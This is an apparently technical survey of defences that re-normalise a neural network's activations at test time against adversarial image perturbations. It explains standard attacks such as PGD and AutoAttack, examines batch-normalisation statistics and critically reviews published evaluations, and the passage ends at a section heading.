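# Re-normalising a network's activations at test time as a defence against adversarial inputs

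## What are adversarial inputs, and what do normalisation layers do?

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. It is usually a photograph, altered too faintly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label. Some defences train the network differently, and others clean the image before it reaches the network. Re-normalisation at test time corrects the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes during classification, mostly by adjusting their means and standard deviations. The image and the trained weights stay the same. Many networks already contain normalisation layers, which work with means and standard deviations, and several of these defences change how those layers behave.

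### Adversarial inputs and the standard attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

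The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This is an L∞ bound. An L2 bound instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Much of the testing uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how such small changes can have a large effect, using only a weighted sum. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n is 3,072. With weights averaging 0.01 in size and ε = 8/255, the sum moves by about 0.96, although no input moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same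 size has no such effect on average, because the positive and negative contributions cancel.

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller such steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. "PGD-20" means PGD with twenty steps.

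*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduces an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Its objective adds the size of the perturbation to a penalty that stays high until a wrong class outscores the right one. A "CW" row in a table of results does not always refer to this attack, however. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, use "CW" for PGD run on a Carlini-Wagner loss within a fixed budget.

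*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest misclassified point, and one, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

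### What the attacker can use, and what robust accuracy measures

All of these except Square Attack need gradients, and therefore access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and can compute gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also grants the white-box attacker full knowledge of the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the particular draws. A black-box attacker cannot see the parameters or compute the model's gradients, but can query the model and observe its outputs, or use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the target.

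Attacks are much more effective when the attacker has access to the network itself. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack, using seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The network classified 50.0% of test images correctly when the perturbations were computed on the network itself, 64.2% when they were computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they were computed on a copy trained only on unmodified images. Its accuracy with no attack was 87.3%. A defence tested only against transfer attacks can therefore look very good.

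A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after an attack. The measured value depends on the attack and is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed within the same budget on images where this one failed. The network just described, unchanged between measurements, had a robust accuracy of 56.1% after one FGSM step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty PGD steps.

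The gap can be much wider. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without tuning it to any of them. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The well-tested CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

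Accuracy reported "under AutoAttack" can come from a reduced version of the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, dropped one of the four attacks as too weak to threaten the models tested, and used only a quarter of the test images because computing power was limited. Leaving out an attack can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed in advance, whereas an attacker designs an adaptive attack using knowledge of the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive attacks as the de facto standard for evaluating defences. These attacks often use two techniques. Gradient averaging, or expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the gradient over many random draws of a randomised defence, so that the attacker follows the general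 trend and not the noise of one draw. Backward-pass approximation (BPDA) leaves the defence unchanged in the forward pass but, when computing gradients, replaces a step that is hard to differentiate with a simple one, often the identity.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the network trains on new adversarial inputs generated throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with FGSM. On MNIST, it cut their network's error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from perturbing inputs in the worst-case direction rather than from noise itself.

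Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's maximisation inside the training objective:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum has no exact solution, so they approximated it with seven PGD steps per training image. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so each weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in natural training, which uses only unmodified data. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, using 30 steps per image for 110 passes through the training set.

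Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, called clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with natural training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and finds robust accuracies of 27–64% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracies of 82–94%. Their clean accuracy is still substantially lower than that of naturally trained models with the same architecture.

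More computing power alone looks like a poor solution to adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the training methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Even then, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, because around a tenth of the perturbed images no longer fit their original label. Working on normalisation is appealing largely because a correction that only changed the arithmetic in a network's existing layers, without retraining, would avoid most of this computation.

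### Feature maps and batch normalisation

A convolutional network, the usual kind in this literature, processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Each grid is called a feature map, and its position in the layer's output is called a channel. A layer with 64 filters therefore has 64 channels and produces 64 feature maps per image. For a batch (a group of images processed together), the layer's output is an array with four axes: image, channel, height and width.

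Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that standardises each channel. For a value x in a given channel it computes

output = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β,

where μ and σ² are a mean and a variance for that channel, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns in training. Subtracting μ centres the values on zero and dividing by the root gives them a spread of about one; γ and β then let the network restore whatever range suits the next layer.

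Everything of interest here turns on where μ and σ² come from. During training they are batch statistics: the layer pools all positions in all the feature maps of that channel across the batch. With m images and maps of p × q values, that makes m·p·q numbers behind a single mean and a single variance. At test time the layer normally uses stored statistics instead. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, write the usual procedure for collecting them as a moving average,

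new stored mean = (1 − τ) · old stored mean + τ · batch mean,

and likewise for the variance. With τ = 0.1, a stored mean of 5 and a batch mean of 8, the stored mean becomes 5.3. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted fixed values at test time so that the output for an image would depend on that image alone.

When μ and σ² are fixed, though, the formula just multiplies by one constant and adds another. Wu and He (2018) remark in *Group Normalization* that the layer then does not really normalise anything. Raising every value in a feature map by d would raise the output by γ·d/σ, and this shift would pass to the next layer. Whether adversarial perturbations cause such shifts is an empirical question.

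A small case shows how much the choice matters. Take one channel with 2 × 2 feature maps, set γ to 1 and β to 0, and ignore c. Image A has the values 1, 1, 7, 7. Image B has 9, 9, 15, 15, and image C has −7, −7, −1, −1. Suppose that training left a stored mean of 5 and a stored standard deviation of 4. The outputs for image A are then:

| Source of the statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | Output for the 1s | Output for the 7s |
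|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from training | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Batch of A and B | 8 | 5 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Batch of A and C | 0 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Image A alone | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In many networks the next operation sets negative values to zero. With stored statistics, this would zero the 1s but not the 7s. With B in the batch, it would zero all of image A's values in this channel, and with C it would zero none of them, even though image A and the weights are the same in every case.

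The last row uses per-input statistics, the mean and standard deviation of one image's own feature map, so other images in the batch have no influence. Instance normalisation works this way. Wu and He describe it as averaging over height and width only, while batch normalisation also averages over images. Ioffe and Szegedy objected that single-example statistics discard the absolute scale of the activations. Images A, B and C all come out as −1, −1, 1, 1, even though the channel responded far more strongly to B than to C.

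The loss reduces accuracy. When Wu and He trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with each type of layer, the error rate was 28.4% with instance normalisation and 23.6% with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation does worse with small batches, which give poor estimates of the statistics. Its error rose to 34.7% when the network was trained with 2 images per processor instead of 32. These networks used their normalisation scheme from the start of training. The effect on clean accuracy of changing the statistics only at test time, when the weights have been fitted to the old ones, has to be measured separately.

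When all images have feature maps of the same size, the batch variance equals the average of the per-input variances plus the variance of the per-input means. For A and B that is 9 + 16 = 25, the square of the 5 in the table. A method can also use both per-input and batch statistics. Feature Statistics with Uncertainty (FSU), a module from *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025), treats each input's mean and standard deviation in a channel as draws from two Gaussian distributions, and estimates the centre and spread of each distribution from the current batch. It then reconstructs the input's mean and standard deviation from these estimates, with random noise of adjustable strength. An image's output under FSU can therefore depend on the other images in its batch.

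## Do attacks change a network's feature statistics?

Correcting feature statistics at test time makes sense if an adversarial perturbation changes the means and standard deviations of the network's activations and this change contributes to the wrong answer. Experiments find such changes, but their size and direction differ between studies. The evidence that these changes cause the errors is much weaker.

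### Measurements of the shift

Awais and colleagues perturbed the whole CIFAR-10 validation set with PGD and passed it through a trained ResNet-20, a common 20-layer network. They compared each channel's statistics in every batch with the stored statistics. The two differed, and channels with a large gap in one batch tended to have a similar gap in the others. The size of the gaps also depended on the attack.

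Batch statistics normally differ somewhat from stored statistics, because a batch is only a sample of the data. Sampling error alone would affect different channels in each batch, so the repeated pattern suggests a systematic cause. The attack is the obvious candidate, but the paper describes no comparison with unattacked batches, and stored statistics can differ from batch statistics for other reasons. For example, in a network that Xie and Yuille trained only on adversarial images, some channels' stored variances still differed from their batch variances at the end of training.

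*Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* compares clean images with images attacked by Carlini and Wagner's method and by PGD-100, using an 18-layer network that had undergone a form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The authors plotted the distributions of the per-input means and standard deviations, averaged over 512 channels of a hidden layer. Both distributions became narrower under both attacks, so the attacked images differed less from one another than the clean ones did. Under PGD, the centre of the means hardly moved, while the standard deviations also became smaller on average. These effects grew with the number of attack steps. The authors infer that attacked images are harder for the network to tell apart.

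The plots cover one network and have no accompanying table of numbers. Averaging over 512 channels could also hide channels that moved the other way. Because the network was adversarially trained, the plots are weak evidence about naturally trained networks, on which the same paper also uses FSU.

Xie and Yuille had earlier found a change in the opposite direction. They trained a 152-layer ImageNet network on clean and adversarial images together, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each. In 20 randomly chosen channels, the stored statistics of the two sets of layers differed clearly, and the adversarial images had the larger means and variances. By contrast, the average per-input variance and the variance of the per-input means both shrink in the FSU plots. These two parts make up the batch variance, so it should shrink too.

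They took the difference as support for a "two-domain hypothesis" that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions and should not share statistics. Their training results fitted this hypothesis. A network trained on both kinds of image with shared normalisation layers classified 20.9% of images correctly under a 2,000-step PGD attack. A network with separate normalisation layers for each kind classified 38.3% correctly, close to the 39.2% for a network trained on adversarial images alone.

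Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's comparison of statistics. The two sets of layers had different learned scales and shifts (γ and β) as well as different stored statistics. A layer's γ and β rescale and shift its output before the next layer receives it, so different values change the statistics of later layers even when the images are the same. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the same way, then passed clean and adversarial images through the same γ and β. The statistics nearly coincided in every layer. When they kept the images the same and switched γ and β instead, the statistics differed widely again.

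So most of the difference in Xie and Yuille's figure may come from the learned parameters. The correction does not fully establish this for ImageNet, because Xie and Yuille expected a smaller gap on simpler datasets such as CIFAR-10. It does show that a comparison of two sets of statistics can easily mix the effect of the attack with other effects.

### The argument that the statistics must shrink

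The FSU paper calls the shift "a universal phenomenon" and offers a proof. It states three propositions, each of which holds "with a high probability" after an attack:

- The variance of the per-input means becomes smaller.
- The average of the per-input variances becomes smaller.
- The variance of the per-input variances becomes smaller.

The proof assumes that, for a network with some robustness, every attacked example lies in the convex hull of the clean examples. This means that each attacked example is a weighted average of clean ones:

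x′ᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ,

where the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The mean of an example is itself an average of its values, so the means combine in the same way. If μ lists the clean means, μ′ the attacked means and W the weights, with one row for each attacked example, then μ′ = Wμ. The authors also assume that the attack leaves the overall mean unchanged. The change in variance is then

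var(μ) − var(μ′) = (1/n) · μᵀ(I − WᵀW)μ,

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose. The variance shrinks if the right-hand side is positive.

The authors argue that attacks usually shrink the variance, based on the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions. An eigenvalue below 1 helps the variance to shrink, and one above 1 helps it to grow. The eigenvalues add up to at most n, so their average is at most 1. The authors also argue that if an attack continued forever, repeated averaging would pull all examples to a single point, where the variance is zero. They conclude that the variance is likely to shrink at every stage before that.

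Neither step guarantees shrinkage. Suppose that four clean examples have means of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and that an attack has these weights:

| Attacked example | Weight on −1 | Weight on first 0 | Weight on second 0 | Weight on 1 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

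Every row satisfies the rules and the overall mean is still zero, but the variance has risen from 0.5 to about 0.98. Averaging cannot push a value beyond the old minimum and maximum, but it can move values from the middle towards the ends. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are about 1.96, 1.96, 0 and 0. Their sum is less than 4, as the proof requires, but two of them are well above 1. A longer attack does not bring the examples together either, because applying the same weights again leaves all four means unchanged. The proof also assumes that the first step's weight matrix is invertible, and this one is not. Replacing 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.98 and 0.02 in the second and third rows makes it invertible, and the variance still rises to 0.97.

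One extra condition would guarantee the first proposition: the columns of W must add up to 1 as well. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. Adding this up over all attacked examples gives

Σᵢ (μ′ᵢ)² ≤ Σⱼ cⱼ (μⱼ)²,

where cⱼ is the sum of column j. If every cⱼ is 1, the right-hand side is the clean sum of squares, and since the overall mean has not changed, the variance cannot grow. In the table the column sums are 1.98, 0.02, 0.02 and 1.98, so the two extreme examples count almost double. Nothing about an attack keeps the columns balanced. An attack that moves many images towards a few typical members of other classes would unbalance them.

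Balanced columns would also guarantee the second proposition, but not the third. For example, suppose four feature maps have the same variance s, so the variance of their variances is zero. The first two are negatives of each other, and the last two are identical. Replacing each map with the average of its pair makes the first two flat, with variance 0, and leaves the last two unchanged. The columns are balanced, but the variance of the variances rises to s²/4.

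The paper's argument for "high probability" is geometric. The list of attacked means is a point in a hypercube bounded by the smallest and largest clean mean, and the variance shrinks if the point falls inside a sphere whose radius is the length of μ. The paper's claim that at least half of the hypercube always lies inside this sphere can fail when there are many examples, although it looks right in the two-dimensional drawings. With 100 clean means, of which one is −1, one is 1 and the rest are 0, the squared radius is 2. A random point in the hypercube has an average squared length of about 33, so almost the whole hypercube lies outside the sphere. Even if the claim were true, it would not give the probability that an attack shrinks the variance, because an attacker does not pick a point at random.

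The convex-hull assumption is doubtful too. The paper supports it with another two-dimensional drawing, in which the attacked example moves towards the other class but stays among the clean examples. Real images have thousands of dimensions, and a perturbation is usually a fine, noise-like pattern. There is no obvious reason a weighted average of ordinary photographs would reproduce that pattern.

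Moreover, the assumption concerns the inputs, whereas FSU works on hidden layers. Setting negative values to zero, as the network does between layers, does not preserve weighted averages. If two inputs give values of 3 and −3 before this step, they give 3 and 0 after it, which average 1.5. An input halfway between them could give 0 both before and after. So even if an attacked image were an exact weighted average of clean images, its feature maps need not be the same weighted average of theirs. The case for shrinkage therefore depends on the density plots.

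### Does the shift cause the errors?

Several papers argue that attacks reduce accuracy by changing the network's feature statistics. *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), whose method takes statistics from a second network, states that adversarial statistics "cause accuracy drops". Awais and colleagues had earlier proposed the same explanation, arguing that batch normalisation makes a network vulnerable because it normalises adversarial inputs with statistics collected from clean ones.

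Two kinds of evidence suggest that attacks change a network's feature statistics. Accuracy under attack rose when batch statistics replaced the stored statistics, and it was also higher in networks that store no statistics. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, a network with batch normalisation classified 23.8% of images correctly, compared with 29.0% for one without any normalisation. A network with layer normalisation, which computes one mean and variance per input across all channels, reached 30.1%. A network with Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights so that training works without normalisation, reached 39.0%. But the Fixup network did worse than the batch normalisation network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 17.9% against 23.7%, so the pattern does not hold for every attack.

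A large enough change in feature statistics can cause errors. In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on the statistics instead of the pixels. They multiplied each channel's mean and standard deviation by factors chosen to raise the loss, and left the rest of the feature map unchanged. When they turned the altered features back into images, the colours and textures had visibly changed, and classifiers did consistently worse on them. In their training setting, however, each factor could differ from 1 by as much as 1.1, enough to more than double a mean or flip its sign. An attack that changes each pixel by 8/255 does not necessarily change the statistics nearly as much.

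Zhang and colleagues gave a naturally trained 18-layer network images with random noise of up to 16/255 per pixel, and images with adversarial perturbations of the same size. They measured how much each type of image shifted the network's feature statistics using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. The adversarial images shifted the statistics about as much as the noisy ones did. The network still classified 86.6% of the noisy images correctly, down from 94.0% without noise, but it got every adversarial image wrong.

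The size of the shift therefore cannot explain why the attack works. The shift might still matter if the attack moves a few sensitive channels in a harmful direction while noise moves them harmlessly, a difference that a distance measure does not capture. Shu and colleagues showed that harmful directions exist. But this claim is narrower than the usual one, and a defence based on it would have to find the right channels as well as restore the typical spread.

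If outdated statistics were the main problem, updating them should help. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, tried this on a naturally trained ResNet-20. They passed adversarial images through the network so that the stored statistics adapted to them, and kept all the learned parameters fixed. They then ran AutoAttack on each version, with a budget of 8/255:

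| What they updated on adversarial images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Stored statistics only | about 93.6% | 0.1–0.4% |
| γ and β only | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Stored statistics, γ and β | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| The whole network, by adversarial training | 82.3% | 41.6% |

New statistics alone gave the network no useful robustness, even with smaller budgets. Xie and Yuille saw something similar on ImageNet. They took a network trained on clean images and fine-tuned its batch-normalisation layers on adversarial ones, but it still misclassified every image under PGD-2000.

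Zhang and colleagues' results with mixed training support the same conclusion. When their network used the γ and β learned from adversarial images, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.2% with statistics from adversarial images and 46.6% with statistics from clean ones. Its robust accuracy was almost zero with either set of statistics when it used the γ and β learned from clean images. The source of the statistics made hardly any difference, as long as they were collected with the same γ and β that the network used at test time.

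Shifted statistics could still explain the attack's success, because AutoAttack computed fresh perturbations against each updated network. These may have shifted the activations away from the new stored values, just as the earlier perturbations had shifted them away from the old ones. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed correction than against a method that recomputes statistics for each batch or input, which could in principle follow the shift.

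### Batch normalisation and fragile features

Another explanation for the link between batch normalisation and vulnerability has little to do with outdated statistics. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) found that removing batch normalisation layers made networks more robust. Awais and colleagues summarise the 2019 paper's explanation as a tilting of the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs the network assigns to different classes. A tilted boundary can separate the training images well and still pass close to many of them, so a small change to one of those images is enough to move it across.

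Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, attribute the increased vulnerability to the features a network learns. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust otherwise. Non-robust features improve accuracy on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse their correlation with the label by making small changes to the image. The paper argues that batch normalisation helps networks learn more features of both kinds, especially non-robust ones.

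Their accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation. Adding batch normalisation to a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 raised its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 95.6%, but lowered its robust accuracy from 29.2% to 9.2% under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25. These figures alone are also consistent with the outdated-statistics account. But the researchers also trained networks on an artificial dataset that contained only non-robust features. A network without batch normalisation never did better than guessing, while one with it began to learn after about 25 passes through the data.

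In another dataset, the robust features of each image indicated one class and the non-robust features a different one. The network with batch normalisation at first classified about 80% of images according to their robust features, but later relied mostly on the non-robust ones. Without batch normalisation, the network relied on robust features throughout. Batch normalisation had changed what the network learned, and a correction at test time would not undo that.

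Other kinds of normalisation allow a more direct test, because layer, group and instance normalisation all compute their statistics from the current input. (Group normalisation does so over groups of channels.) They store nothing, so nothing can go out of date. If outdated statistics were the cause, networks with these layers should be about as robust as networks with no normalisation. Benz and colleagues found that they were consistently less robust:

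| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | No normalisation | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 (11 layers) | 51.3% | 39.3% | 31.4% | 42.4% | 39.4% |
| VGG16 (16 layers) | 34.0% | 28.6% | 13.4% | 28.9% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 (50 layers) | 29.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% |

This contradicts the result of Awais and colleagues, whose network with layer normalisation was slightly more robust than their network without normalisation. The two groups used different networks and attacks. Benz and colleagues tested more architectures and also saw the drop on ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so their result deserves more weight. Stored statistics may still add to the problem in some networks, but they do not appear to be its main source.

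### Can an attack succeed without changing the statistics?

A mean and a standard deviation describe very little of a feature map. A 2 × 2 map with the values 1, 1, 7, 7 has the same mean and standard deviation as one with 7, 7, 1, 1, although the high values are on opposite sides. A later layer that is sensitive to position would respond quite differently to the two maps, but a correction based only on these two statistics could not detect the change.

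An attacker who can only change pixels has less freedom than this, because each change to the image affects many channels at once. Still, keeping both statistics fixed in a 512-channel layer imposes 1,024 constraints, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values. For very small perturbations, that leaves at least 2,048 independent directions for changing the image. Some of these may lead to a wrong label within the budget, but the count alone isn't enough to tell. An attacker could search for such directions by running PGD with a penalty on changes in the statistics.

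An attack can succeed through the pattern within the feature maps, even when shifts in their statistics are removed. An instance-normalisation layer completely removes any shift that an attack causes in the feature statistics before it, yet networks with these layers were the easiest to fool in nearly all of Benz and colleagues' comparisons. They should have been unusually hard to fool if attacks depended on passing such shifts from layer to layer. These networks had used instance normalisation since the start of training, so the result does not carry over directly to a network that receives the correction only at test time.

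Benz and colleagues suspect that instance normalisation does harm because it removes information about an image's style, such as its colours. Changing an image's style usually takes large changes in pixel values, which a small perturbation budget rules out. If they are right, the means and standard deviations are among the properties of a network's activations that are hardest for an attacker to manipulate.

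## What happens when the stored statistics are replaced?

Updating the stored statistics on attacked images gave a network no useful protection. A defence can instead compute new statistics for every batch or image. Test-batch normalisation takes them from the images the network is classifying. Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks take them from another network that processes the same image. Both raised accuracy under attack in their authors' experiments, but the attacks were too weak, or too poorly described, to show how much of the gain is real.

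### Statistics from the test batch

Test-batch normalisation began as a remedy for ordinary image changes, such as blur, fog or a different camera. In 2020, Schneider et al. and Nado et al. separately applied it to photographs with simulated corruptions of this kind. Each batch-normalisation layer keeps its learned scale and shift but computes μ and σ² from the current test batch, as it did with each training batch.

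Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, explain when this should work. Suppose a corruption multiplies all of a channel's values by a positive number a and adds b. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation aσ, so the layer computes

(ax + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ,

which is what it would have computed without the corruption. Real corruptions are messier, but the method still helps. With batch statistics, a naturally trained 50-layer network classified 49.0% of corrupted ImageNet photographs correctly, up from 39.0%. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 75.2% to 74.4%.

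Batch statistics cancel only the part of a shift that the images in a batch have in common. Fog affects every photograph in roughly the same way, but an attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, so the resulting shifts can differ. Suppose a batch contains the earlier feature maps of image A (1, 1, 7, 7) and image B (9, 9, 15, 15), with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5. If an attack raises both maps by 2, the mean rises to 10 and A's outputs stay at −1.4 and −0.2. If the attack raises A by 2 and lowers B by 2, the mean stays at 8, the standard deviation falls to about 3.6, and A's outputs become −1.4 and 0.3. The second output is now positive, so it passes to the next layer instead of becoming zero.

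Awais and colleagues tested the idea, without any retraining, on naturally trained networks with 18 layers for ImageNet and 20 for the other datasets. They classified the attacked images in batches of 128, the same size as in training, and compared the results of using stored statistics and statistics from the attacked batch. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with stored statistics and then with batch statistics. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

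| Dataset | PGD budget | Clean images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 7.7% → 69.3% | 6.9% → 46.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 93.7% → 93.6% | 1.5% → 32.3% | 2.2% → 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1% → 87.2% | 23.1% → 46.6% | 23.7% → 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9% → 58.7% | 7.3% → 18.5% | 8.8% → 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7% → 63.5% | 4.4% → 19.0% | 3.4% → 21.0% |

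Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.02 is about 5/255 and 0.008 is about 2/255. Accuracy rose on every dataset, and also under FGSM and two other iterative attacks. The researchers took this as proof that outdated statistics make batch normalisation vulnerable. But the gain varied a lot with the architecture. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 55.1% for a 50-layer ResNet, but only from 53.7% to 57.6% for a 16-layer VGG network.

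Some of the accuracies before replacement are suspiciously high for networks with no defence. An 11-layer VGG network scored 63.6% under PGD with stored statistics. Benz and colleagues measured 39.3% for a VGG network of that depth with batch normalisation, using an L2 budget of 0.25. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.02 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.1, more than four times that budget. The two budgets are not strictly comparable and the networks were not identical, but PGD probably stopped well short of the worst perturbation in the test by Awais and colleagues, who do not give the number of steps.

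In a small MNIST experiment, *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (Goel, 2020) reports 69% accuracy under FGSM with test-time batch normalisation, against 23% for a baseline. This adds little evidence, because Goel trained a new network with added batch-normalisation layers for the comparison, which therefore doesn't isolate the effect of normalising at test time. Goel considered 69% too low to be worth testing against PGD.

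### Did the attack take the batch statistics into account?

When a layer uses batch statistics, changing one value in a feature map also changes the mean and standard deviation that apply to every other value in that channel. If the layer pools n values and z denotes its outputs before the learned scale and shift, the effect of input value j on output i is

∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/σ) · ([i = j] − 1/n − zᵢzⱼ/n),

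where [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same value and 0 otherwise. The term 1/n comes from the mean and the last term from the standard deviation. An attack that treats both statistics as constants keeps only [i = j]. The missing terms are tiny for any single pair of values, but they add up when an attack changes thousands of values together. They also connect different images. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) points out that the loss on one image has a non-zero gradient with respect to perturbations of other images in the batch.

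Raising the maps of images A and B by 2 changes none of the outputs, because the layer cancels a shift common to both. With the shortcut of holding the batch statistics constant, the gradient instead predicts that every output will rise by 2/5, or 0.4. An attacker who relies on this gradient wastes part of the perturbation budget on such shifts, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. The full gradient predicts no change from a common shift, so the attacker can use the budget for more useful changes, such as raising A while lowering B.

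Awais and colleagues do not state whether their gradients passed through the batch statistics. According to their code's documentation, the attacks come from advertorch, a library of ready-made attacks. Such a library differentiates whatever model it receives, so the answer depends on how the normalisation layers were configured during the attack, which the documentation does not specify.

If the layers used stored statistics during the attack and batch statistics only afterwards, the experiment was a transfer attack between two versions of the same network. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, so accuracy would probably have risen even if the new statistics did not correct the activations. If the attack used batch statistics but held them constant, it was closer to the real defence but still missed the part of the gradient that passes through those statistics. The 46.6% on CIFAR-10 is a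 fair white-box result only if the attack used the full gradient.

Training code often mixes the two kinds of statistics. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), for example, the attacks use stored statistics while the training loss uses batch statistics. This is legitimate for generating training images, but in a test of batch statistics as a defence, it would mean that the attacks were computed without the defence in place.

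The early work also received little attention. A year later, *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) still described the effect of earlier test-time adaptation methods on adversarial perturbations as "not known". The defence in that paper also optimises the layers' learned parameters at test time.

### A smaller gain after adversarial training

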